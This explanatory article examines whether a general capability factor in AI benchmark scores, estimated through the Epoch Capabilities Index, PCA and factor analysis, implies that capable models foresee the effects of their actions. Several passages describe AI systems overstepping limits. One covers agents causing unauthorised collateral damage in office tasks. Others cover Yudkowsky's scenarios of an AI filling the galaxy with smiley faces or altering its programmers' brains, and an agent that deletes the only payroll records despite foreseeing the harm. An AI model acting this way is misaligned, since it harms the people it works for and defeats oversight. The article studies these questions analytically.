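# Whether general capability predicts how well AI models forecast events and foresee the effects of actions

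## What is a general capability factor, and what argument rests on it?

A general capability factor is a single quantity, inferred from many test scores, that accounts for much of the difference between AI models. The tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, in subjects like mathematics, programming and science. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are tested on many benchmarks, and a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others.

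The idea of a general capability factor comes from psychology. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest, and he proposed that a common factor, *g*, was behind this. Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for the pattern in which every test correlates positively with every other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the method to AI models, treating benchmarks as the mental tests and each model release as a person taking them.

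If every useful skill improves with one underlying quantity, the ability to foresee the effects of one's actions may improve with it too. A model capable enough to cause a disaster would then also be capable enough to foresee it. Judging this reassuring argument takes some statistics.

### A factor in a small table

Suppose that four models, A to D, sit three benchmarks. The scores are invented and give the percentage of correct answers.

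| Model | Maths | Coding | Puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 36 | 38 | 32 |
| B | 38 | 42 | 52 | 44 |
| C | 64 | 58 | 46 | 56 |
| D | 80 | 64 | 60 | 68 |

The models rank in the same order on maths and coding, with D at the top and A at the bottom, and in almost the same order on puzzles. So one number per model could replace all three scores without losing much information. The simplest choice is the average in the last column, which is a crude estimate of the factor. It can only be an estimate, since nobody observes the factor itself. Real analyses use a statistical procedure to set how much weight each benchmark gets.

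The average rises by 12 points from each model to the next. On the best-fitting straight line through each benchmark's scores, the same step is a rise of 20 points in maths, 10 in coding and 6 in puzzles. A benchmark's loading is how strongly its scores move with the factor, so here maths has a high loading and puzzles a low one. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives comparable numbers for real benchmarks. In it, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculates the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has a weight of 0.30 in that sum, and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, has a weight of 0.19.

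The line for puzzles predicts a score of 46 for model B and 52 for model C, but B scored 52 and C scored 46. These gaps of +6 and −6 are called residuals. A residual is the part of a model's score on a task that the factor does not predict. It may come from luck or from a real strength or weakness; B's developer may have trained it on puzzles, for example. A factor can summarise a whole table well and still predict one model's score on one task badly.

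To say how far two rankings agree, researchers mostly use another of Spearman's inventions, the rank correlation, written ρ (rho). For *n* models it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones land somewhere around 0. Maths and coding agree perfectly, so ρ = 1. Between maths and puzzles, B and C trade places, each moving by one, so Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Epoch AI prefers this measure to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation when it compares benchmarks, because scores bunch up as a benchmark becomes too easy or too hard and the relation between two benchmarks is then rarely a straight line.

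A correlation of 0.8 across only four models is weak evidence. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those orders correlate with the maths ranking at 0.8 or better, so chance alone would produce a figure that high one time in six. Studies of real models usually include a few dozen, which helps a lot but still leaves wide margins of error.

### What an ECI number means

This research repeatedly uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate general capability. Epoch AI computes the index from dozens of benchmarks by jointly fitting one curve per benchmark to all the scores. Epoch likens it to an IQ test. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. It has no maximum, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

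The scale is linear in the sense that a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Other things people care about may not rise linearly with the score. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. METR, a testing organisation, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

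In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which scores about 126 on the index, got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5, at 150, got 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. Some models score well above or below what their index score would predict on a particular test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 146, solved 10% of those FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5 mini, two points lower on the index, solved 20%.

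Epoch gives a model an ECI only if it has results from at least four benchmarks. It acknowledges that developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to popular benchmarks. It also notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain, which matters for the argument about catastrophe.

### Forecasting, foreseeing and acting

Forecasting, consequence reasoning and acting on a prediction are easy to confuse, but an AI agent could be good at one and bad at another. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's server. It would be forecasting if it estimated how likely the disk is to fill up by Friday if everyone carries on as usual. It would be reasoning about consequences if it worked out what will break if it deletes a certain folder. If it works out that the folder holds the only copy of the payroll records, it might act on that prediction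 and leave the folder alone, or it might delete the folder anyway.

Forecasting, in the narrow sense, means putting a probability on an event that the forecaster does not influence. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, consists of questions about such events. One example, from Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre individual medley world record on 28 October 2025.

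The Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², is the usual way to grade such an answer, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A model that gives McIntosh a 90% chance of keeping the record scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if she keeps it and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if she loses it. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question, and a perfect one scores 0.

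The squaring is there to reward honesty. If an event truly has probability *q*, the average score of a forecaster who states *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term is due to chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The forecaster controls only (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when the stated probability equals the true one and grows if the forecaster exaggerates or hedges.

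A lower Brier score means better forecasts and a higher ECI means a more capable model, so the raw correlation between the two would be negative when capability helps. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) therefore flips the sign. A positive ρ then means that more capable models do better, and a negative ρ means that they do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling.

Consequence reasoning is predicting what an action will cause, including effects that nobody asked for. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use probability notation to distinguish it from forecasting. P(Y) is the chance that Y happens, P(Y | X) is the chance of Y given that X is observed, and P(Y | do(X)) is the chance of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen. Their setting is Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-run civilisations grow, trade and fight. Suppose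 that republics in the game tend to have full treasuries. Republican government could bring in money, or rich civilisations could be more likely to become republics. If the second explanation is right, seeing a republic is good evidence of wealth, but turning a poor despotism into a republic would not improve its treasury. A model that had learned only the association would forecast well but give bad advice about changing governments to raise money.

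Predictions about the effects of an action are hard to score in real life because nobody can rerun last year with, for example, a different interest rate. A game is easy to rerun. Lee and colleagues copy a saved game, change one thing (they switch a civilisation to a republic, or add 500 gold to its treasury), let the altered game run on, and score the model's forecasts against the result. *CivWorldBench* (2026) also uses Freeciv and scores models separately on forecasting from associations, inferring hidden traits and rules from observations, and predicting the effect of an intervention.

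Even these tests are easier than an agent's real task, because the evaluator picks the intervention and names the quantity to predict, for example gold, cities or technologies. An agent at work has to think of what its action might affect, such as the payroll records, without being prompted.

Whether agents act on their predictions can only be studied through their behaviour. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives agents 201 tasks in simulated office software and counts collateral damage, meaning unauthorised side effects, even in runs where the agent completes the task. This count can't distinguish an agent that wrecked a colleague's calendar without foreseeing it from one that foresaw the damage and went ahead.

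### The argument

With these terms in place, the comforting thought becomes an argument with three premises:

1. The skills of AI models rise together with general capability.
2. Foreseeing the effects of one's actions is one of those skills.
3. The skill needed to cause a catastrophe comes only with high general capability.
4. Therefore, a model able to cause a catastrophe would foresee it.

Versions of this argument predate the benchmark data and appeal to the idea of intelligence itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a powerful AI, trained to value smiling human faces, that fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Bill Hibbard replied in 2006 that such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quotes the exchange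 and sides with Hibbard. He sees the same inconsistency in the scenario of an unstoppable AI that makes people happy by forcing them onto a dopamine drip. He argues that a system that intelligent would know its own reasoning can go wrong, and would take its programmers' horrified protests as a sign that it had.

The psychologist Steven Pinker reached a similar verdict in 2018 in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because the AI in them is brilliant enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence." But Pinker rejects premise 1, describing intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each good for its own kind of problem. His conclusion therefore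 rests on his definition of intelligence, which seems to conflict with this description. If the gadgets are separate, there is no obvious reason an AI couldn't have the one for rewiring brains and lack the one for noticing side effects.

Yudkowsky's answer, which Loosemore also quotes, is that his critics imagine a ghost in the machine, a sensible spirit that reads over its own code and corrects the programmers' mistakes. A real system would just run the code. If told to satisfy its programmers, it might find that altering their brains satisfies them better than any change to its plans. This dispute is about how an AI would act, and the conclusion, even if true, would settle little about that. The AI in the smiley story may foresee the outcome in perfect detail, but it goes ahead because that outcome is its goal. Pinker says that goals are extraneous to intelligence. He uses this point to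 deny that smart machines would crave power, but it counts equally against the hope that foresight brings restraint.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They split a model's errors into bias, where it makes the same mistake every time, and variance, where its results differ from run to run. They think scale alone is unlikely to remove the variance, and they suggest that future AIs may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour. A model with this problem could give the right answer about a dangerous action nine times out of ten and take the action the other time.

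Some steps of this argument have more direct evidence than others. Tables of benchmark scores test premise 1, and they can show whether skills have risen together so far, but not why. Premise 2 needs results on interventions and side effects. Forecasting scores are much more plentiful, but they are only indirect evidence, because a model can forecast from associations alone. Premise 3 depends on whether a narrow system could have a dangerous skill, and Epoch's remark about specialised models with low index scores is a reason for caution. The step to the conclusion depends on the residuals, or how far individual models depart from the trend, since a trend across many models doesn't guarantee that any particular model has both skills. The argument doesn't address whether an agent that foresees harm will hold back, but counts of collateral damage are evidence about that.

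## How much of the variation in benchmark scores does one factor explain?

A single factor explains between half and nine tenths of the variation in benchmark scores in most studies that estimate this share. The share depends heavily on which models and benchmarks a study includes. Epoch AI, which uses unusually varied benchmarks, gets about half. Other researchers divide the scores into three or even eight factors, but they disagree with Epoch less than they appear to.

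### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most common way to get such a figure. It starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst usually rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. The total variance then equals the number of benchmarks. Next, the analyst gives each benchmark a weight, choosing the weights that maximize the variance of the models' weighted sums. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance. The resulting sum is the first principal component. Each later component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components, and the process continues until no variance remains.

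In the invented scores of models A to D from the previous section, the Pearson correlation is 0.995 between maths and coding, 0.77 between maths and puzzles, and 0.71 between coding and puzzles. The first component has weights of 0.60 for maths, 0.59 for coding and 0.53 for puzzles. It explains 2.66 of the total variance of 3, or 89%. The second component, which contrasts puzzles with the other two tests, explains the remaining 11%.

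There is a handy link between the first component's share and the correlations. If *k* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the share is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*,

which is close to *r* itself when there are many benchmarks. Real correlations are never all equal, but putting their average into the formula gives a lower bound. The average in the example is 0.825, so the first component must have at least 88% of the variance, and it has 89%.

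Even a table of random numbers has a first component, because some columns correlate by chance. This effect is large in small tables. With four models and three benchmarks, the first component of random data usually explains more than half of the variance. Parallel analysis accounts for this by running PCA on many random tables with as many rows and columns as the real one. A component of the real data counts only if it explains more variance than the component of the same rank in nearly all of the random tables.

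### Epoch's components

Epoch AI applied both methods to the scores behind the ECI, which at the time came from 39 benchmarks. It kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. When a model had scores at several reasoning settings, Epoch used the highest.

PCA needs a complete table of scores, but nobody runs every model on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a very similar dataset of 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which contained only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores.

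Epoch filled in each model's missing scores by finding the five models with the most similar results on other benchmarks and averaging their scores on the missing one, giving closer matches more weight. It did these calculations in logits, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score as a fraction. Logits stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 99% is more than six times as large in logits as a rise from 50% to 59%.

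Filling in missing scores this way probably makes the first component look somewhat stronger than it is. Each filled-in score is roughly what similar models got, so the table leaves out cases where a model would have done surprisingly well or badly on a benchmark it never took.

With the gaps filled, the first component explained about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive. The twelve benchmarks that carry 80% of the total weight have weights between 0.19 and 0.30, a narrow range given that they cover research mathematics, computer-aided design, video games and fixing bugs in real software. By the formula above, explaining half of the variance corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.5.

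The second component was barely larger than the second component in the random tables, and the remaining ones were no larger than noise would produce. Epoch nicknamed the second component "Claudiness". It has positive weights on The Agent Company (simulated office work, 0.42), OSUniverse and OSWorld (operating a computer, 0.37 and 0.35) and a factory-building game. It has negative weights on VideoMME (understanding videos, −0.35), a test of visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI.

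Parallel analysis tests only a component's size. Noise would be unlikely to put five Claude models at one end and five OpenAI models at the other, so the component is probably real, if small. Filling in missing scores from each model's nearest neighbours may have exaggerated it, though, because a Claude model's neighbours are likely to include other Claude models.

Some of the other half of the variance may reflect real skills. PCA detects patterns that several benchmarks share, so a skill that only one benchmark tests would not form a sizeable component and would be indistinguishable from noise in this analysis. PCA also can't show whether the first component reflects one ability or many abilities that developers train at the same time.

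### The model behind the ECI

Ho and colleagues take a different route, which Epoch uses for the ECI. They assume from the start that one number per model is enough. They admit that this is not strictly true and adopt it for simplicity. Each model *m* has a capability *C*ₘ, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*ᵦ and a slope *α*ᵦ. The predicted score is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

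The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Psychologists use nearly the same formula in item response theory to relate a person's ability to the difficulty of a single exam question.

For example, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65. WinoGrande, a test of working out which noun a sentence refers to, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5's predicted score is σ(1 × (2.65 − 0)) = 1/(1 + e⁻²·⁶⁵) ≈ 0.93, or 93%. The predicted score for the original GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, is 83%. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65, GPT-5 would get 50%. GPT-4 would get 26% if the slope were 1 and 1.5% if it were 4.

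The researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty and slope to round numbers to fix the scale, which the scores alone can't determine. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. A least-squares fit then finds the other 253 numbers (179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes) from the 1,324 known scores. Unlike PCA, this method can skip missing scores.

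Epoch converts these capabilities to ECI scores by multiplying them by one constant and adding another. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81. If that version is set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, one unit of capability equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-4's ECI is then 125, close to the 126 in Epoch's own data.

The fitted curves account for 86% of the variance in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Much of the 86% comes from the difference between easy and hard benchmarks, which PCA removes by centring each benchmark's scores, so it is not comparable with the half from Epoch's PCA. The fit within individual benchmarks is a better comparison, averaging 71% for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures are still well above a half, but they leave out the benchmarks with the least data, and an S-shaped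 curve can fit bends that a straight line misses.

The residuals match Epoch's second component. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than its capability predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which tests locating photographs, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for images. Epoch now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160 does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model at 160, but worse on the others.

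Ho and colleagues tested the single capability score more strictly by using it to predict METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variance, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. So pooling benchmarks seems to filter out some of what is peculiar to each one. However, the test used only a couple of dozen models, and fewer for most of the individual benchmarks. Six benchmarks predicted time horizons better than the pooled score did, each with data on no more than 13 models.

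The single number also separates generations of models much better than it separates rival models. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten most capable models are within about 0.2 units of one another, a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On a benchmark like WinoGrande, where scores rise slowly with capability, a gap of that size corresponds to at most 5 percentage points, half the typical error. Benchmarks where scores rise faster separate such models better, but a developer's particular strengths can easily outweigh a difference that small.

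The fit also depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues say that theirs lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would about double its weight, even with no change in any model's answers. Such choices don't seem to drive the broad trend. When the researchers dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the median rate of progress at the frontier was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

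### Correlations between benchmarks

PCA and the ECI both summarise correlations between pairs of benchmarks, which Epoch AI has also published. The median rank correlation is 0.73. Epoch sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another maths test. These correlations are perhaps the most direct evidence for a general factor, because they involve no filled-in scores and no assumption about how many factors there are.

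Epoch's write-up gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. One paragraph also swaps the two medians, which would make correlations higher across categories than within them. The order given here is almost certainly right, because Epoch also says the correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.

Some of the correlations rest on very little data, because Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would correlate at 0.7 or higher about one time in nine. The median over many pairs is much steadier than any single correlation, but the pairs are not independent because they share models.

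The range of models compared matters at least as much. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from those of other benchmarks. In the invented table, maths and puzzle scores correlate well overall but rank the two middle models differently. Benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly across six years of progress but weakly among the models on sale today.

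Epoch also reports that the ECI has a median correlation of 0.90 with its benchmarks, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. This is circular, because each benchmark is an input to the index. Even fifteen unrelated benchmarks would each correlate at about 0.26 with their average, because each is part of it. But the circularity accounts for only a little of the 0.90. If fifteen benchmarks all correlated with one another at 0.73, each would correlate at 0.87 with the average of all fifteen and at 0.84 with the average of the other fourteen. The bigger problem is that the 0.90 mostly restates the 0.73, so it isn't a second piece of evidence.

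### Why other studies count more factors

Psychologists often prefer factor analysis to PCA. Factor analysis splits each test's variance into a part shared with other tests and a part unique to that test, and models only the shared part. When the factors are uncorrelated, the square of a test's loading on a factor is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 29 models from 2020 to early 2023, including several versions of GPT-3. They found three factors across 27 tasks: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling, which is predicting the next piece of a text. They concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". But the factors correlate with one another, at up to 0.51, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. By the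 formula above, a single component would account for at least 58% of the variance in the same data. The three-factor model also fit poorly, as expected with only 29 models for 27 tasks.

A year later, Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models from a public leaderboard in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, after removing near-duplicates from an initial 3,862. Their twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with a typical 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. They expected a general factor and four narrower ones. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor statistical model fit badly, so they settled on a general factor plus one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

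In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) ran PCA on the benchmark scores of 77 base models, which have not yet been tuned to follow instructions. The first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises maths and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, the highest count. The factors have labels such as long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the same kind of factor analysis on 156 models and found one factor.

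| Study | Models | Tests | How they chose the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method (balances fit and simplicity) | Three factors, 82% of variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then model fit | General factor with 65.6%, plus one narrower factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Looked at the largest components | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
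| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% target | Eight factors |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser's rule | One component with 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor with 75% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for choosing the number of factors. Kaiser's rule keeps any component with more variance than a single benchmark has. This is lenient in a large table. With 60 models and 44 tests, well over a dozen components would pass even if the scores were pure noise. Maimon and colleagues also wanted their factors to explain 85% of the variance, which pushes the number up further. Some of their eight factors are weak. The one for social and ethical judgment has no loading stronger than 0.38, so it explains at most about 14% of the variance in any one task. But all eight reappeared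 when the researchers left out a random 30% of the models, and distinct skills merged when they allowed only six or seven factors. Parallel analysis is stricter about noise, but Ilić and Gignac note that it gets the number of factors wrong in about a quarter of cases.

Rotation makes an even bigger difference to how the results look. Factor analysis finds the space that the factors span but lets the analyst choose the axes, just as you can describe a position on a map by north and east or by north-east and south-east. Maimon and colleagues used varimax rotation, which chooses uncorrelated axes so that each factor has strong loadings on a few tasks and weak ones on the rest. This makes the factors easier to name, but it also breaks up any general factor by design, so their eight skills are compatible with a strong common trend. In fact, they found that across 13 of the models, the plain average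 of all task scores matched ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, more closely than the average of the eight skill scores did. The rank correlations were about 0.86 and 0.73, respectively.

A general factor also looks stronger when the tests resemble one another. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and their three knowledge scores correlated with each other at 0.98 or more. They acknowledge that a narrow set of tests may have inflated the general factor. Krakauer got the highest share of all, 90%, with only five benchmarks. In his wider set of six, HumanEval (short programming problems) had a correlation of just 0.04 with MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), which was not among those five, although a pair of benchmarks in the wider set may have as few as five models in common. Burnell and colleagues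 and Maimon and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, including raw text prediction, judging the sentiment of film reviews and detecting social bias.

The choice of models can also split a factor. Burnell and colleagues mixed models tuned to follow instructions with models that were not. Tuning correlated at +0.44 with their reasoning factor and −0.50 with language modelling, which helps explain why those skills formed separate factors in their data. The split might well be weaker in a sample of only tuned models. Factors derived from one generation of models may also fit the next less well. Maimon and colleagues derived their factors from 48 older models and used them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones. The error was three to four times as large as for the older models.

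Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes Ilić and Gignac's result as a two-factor model, while others cite it as evidence for a single general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fits one general factor to leaderboard scores, then adds correlations between particular pairs of tests that the factor doesn't explain. For instance, MMLU and GSM8K scores correlate more strongly than the general factor predicts, probably because both tests contain mathematics. Another researcher could have called that extra correlation a maths factor.

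A factor that explains little of the variance in benchmark scores can still matter a great deal for a particular kind of task. Ruan and colleagues used their components, which came from simple benchmarks, to predict how well models perform as agents on two sets of multi-step tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. The relation they fitted on models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted GPT-4's performance. They identify programming ability as the main driver of the agent scores, yet the component that mostly reflects programming explains less than a tenth of the variance in their benchmark table. Keeping only the general component, which explains nearly 80% of the variance, would have discarded some of the information most relevant to agents.

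## Is the factor one ability, or many abilities trained at the same time?

Benchmark scores have not settled this question. The general factor weakens when researchers control for release date or model size, but it doesn't disappear, and what remains fits either answer. The answer matters for foresight because a skill that nobody trains will improve along with the others only if one ability lies behind them all, or if the skills at least have a lot in common.

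### Two explanations for the same table

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of this work.

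The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next piece of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

A table of scores looks much the same whether models differ in one ability or in many abilities trained at the same time. In the invented scores from the first section, model D beats model A by 58 points in maths and 28 in coding. D may have more of one underlying ability, or its developer may have spent more than A's on maths data and, separately, more on coding data. The two explanations differ only on whether training a model on maths alone would also improve its coding. In the notation used earlier for consequence reasoning, the table shows P(good at coding | good at maths), but choosing between the explanations requires P(good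 at coding | do(train on maths)).

If no developer trains models to foresee side effects, foresight still improves in the deep world. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each skill to improve it, and Epoch expects little "tailwind" from generalisation. Customer demand might still lead developers to improve foresight, for example if agents kept deleting customers' files, but a high index score wouldn't show that developers had responded.

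A middle position comes from an old dispute in psychology that Krakauer applies to AI. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that tests would also correlate if each one drew on its own mixture of many small, independent abilities, because the mixtures would overlap. If each test draws equally on a random half of these abilities, two tests share about half of what they use and correlate at about 0.5, which is roughly the average correlation that Epoch's component analysis implies. On this view, an untrained skill improves to the extent that it uses abilities that developers train for other reasons. For example, predicting that deleting a folder will break the payroll presumably uses some of the same knowledge as programming.

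Epoch leans slightly towards the view that the factor reflects many abilities trained at the same time. It cites, as weak evidence, the small second component in its analysis, which suggests that Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, is better evidence, though such training could also transfer widely.

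Maimon and colleagues report a similar result for their eight factors. On seven of them, the best models had 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), fewer than the largest models, and their training closely matched the skill. Few models in the sample had more than 70 billion parameters, so the result may understate how much size can help.

### Date, compute and the range of models

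Primary school children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Release date can play the role of age for AI models. Epoch AI notes that general capability correlates strongly with both release date and training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. This is why models released years apart rank in a similar order on almost any test (see the previous section).

The effect is strong enough to hide differences in subject between benchmarks. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* describes an attempt to group benchmarks by their scores. The resulting groups reflected when each benchmark appeared, and therefore which models had been tested on it, rather than its subject.

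In Krakauer's data, a linear trend over release dates explains 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. If release date were the only thing the two tests had in common, their scores would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72) ≈ 0.58.

The opposite problem arises when a study compares only similar models. Let *r* be the correlation between capability and the score on some task across a wide range of models. Suppose a second study uses a narrower range, and *u* is its standard deviation of capability divided by the first study's. The second study should then find a correlation of

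*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If the correlation between capability and a task is 0.70 in a group of models, halving the spread in capability lowers it to 0.44. In the original group, capability accounts for 0.70² = 0.49 of the variance in the task, and everything else accounts for 0.51. Halving the spread divides capability's contribution by four, to about 0.12, while the other 0.51 stays the same. Capability's share is then 0.12/0.63, or about 19%, and the square root of that is 0.44. Doubling the spread instead would raise the correlation from 0.70 to 0.89.

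The models' skills are related in the same way in all three cases. A correlation of 0.44 in a study of this year's leading models may therefore be fully consistent with a correlation of 0.70 in a study of several generations. The formula assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter along it, which does not hold when benchmark scores are near 0% or 100%.

Correlations between two benchmarks fall further, because each benchmark adds its own scatter. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.70 only because both depend on capability, halving the spread of capability among the models lowers the correlation to 0.37.

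### Removing date and size

Several researchers have tried to remove these influences and see how much of the general factor remains. Ryan Kearns did this for model size in the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He used 4,395 openly available models and 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

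Using ordinary factor analysis, he found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share. A curve based on parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When he removed the effect of size from every task, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula in the previous section, an average correlation of 0.48 across 19 tasks still implies a first component that accounts for about half of the variance.

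Kearns then built a model in which each ability depends partly on size and partly on other things, and each score depends on the abilities plus an error. Its three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so none is dominant. A version without the size term splits the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, which is evidence against Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was an illusion created by size. Both versions first convert the scores so that an S-shaped relation becomes a straight line, and this conversion, not the size term, seems to have broken up the general factor. The new model predicted 12 of 19 held-out tasks better than a method based on principal components, but the average improvement was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64).

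Krakauer removed the effect of release date instead. His table covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing, so his main analysis uses five benchmarks and the 19 models with scores on all of them. Subtracting each benchmark's trend over time lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. So a model that was unusually good at maths for its release date tended to be unusually good at coding too.

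Krakauer also argues that the general factor peaked and is now declining as developers specialise. Its share was 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. Each group has only seven models. He rules out a time trend because the periods are short, but the first lasted 13 months and the second six. If capability varied half as much in the second group, the narrower range alone would lower the share from 92% to about 75%. No second component passed parallel analysis in either period.

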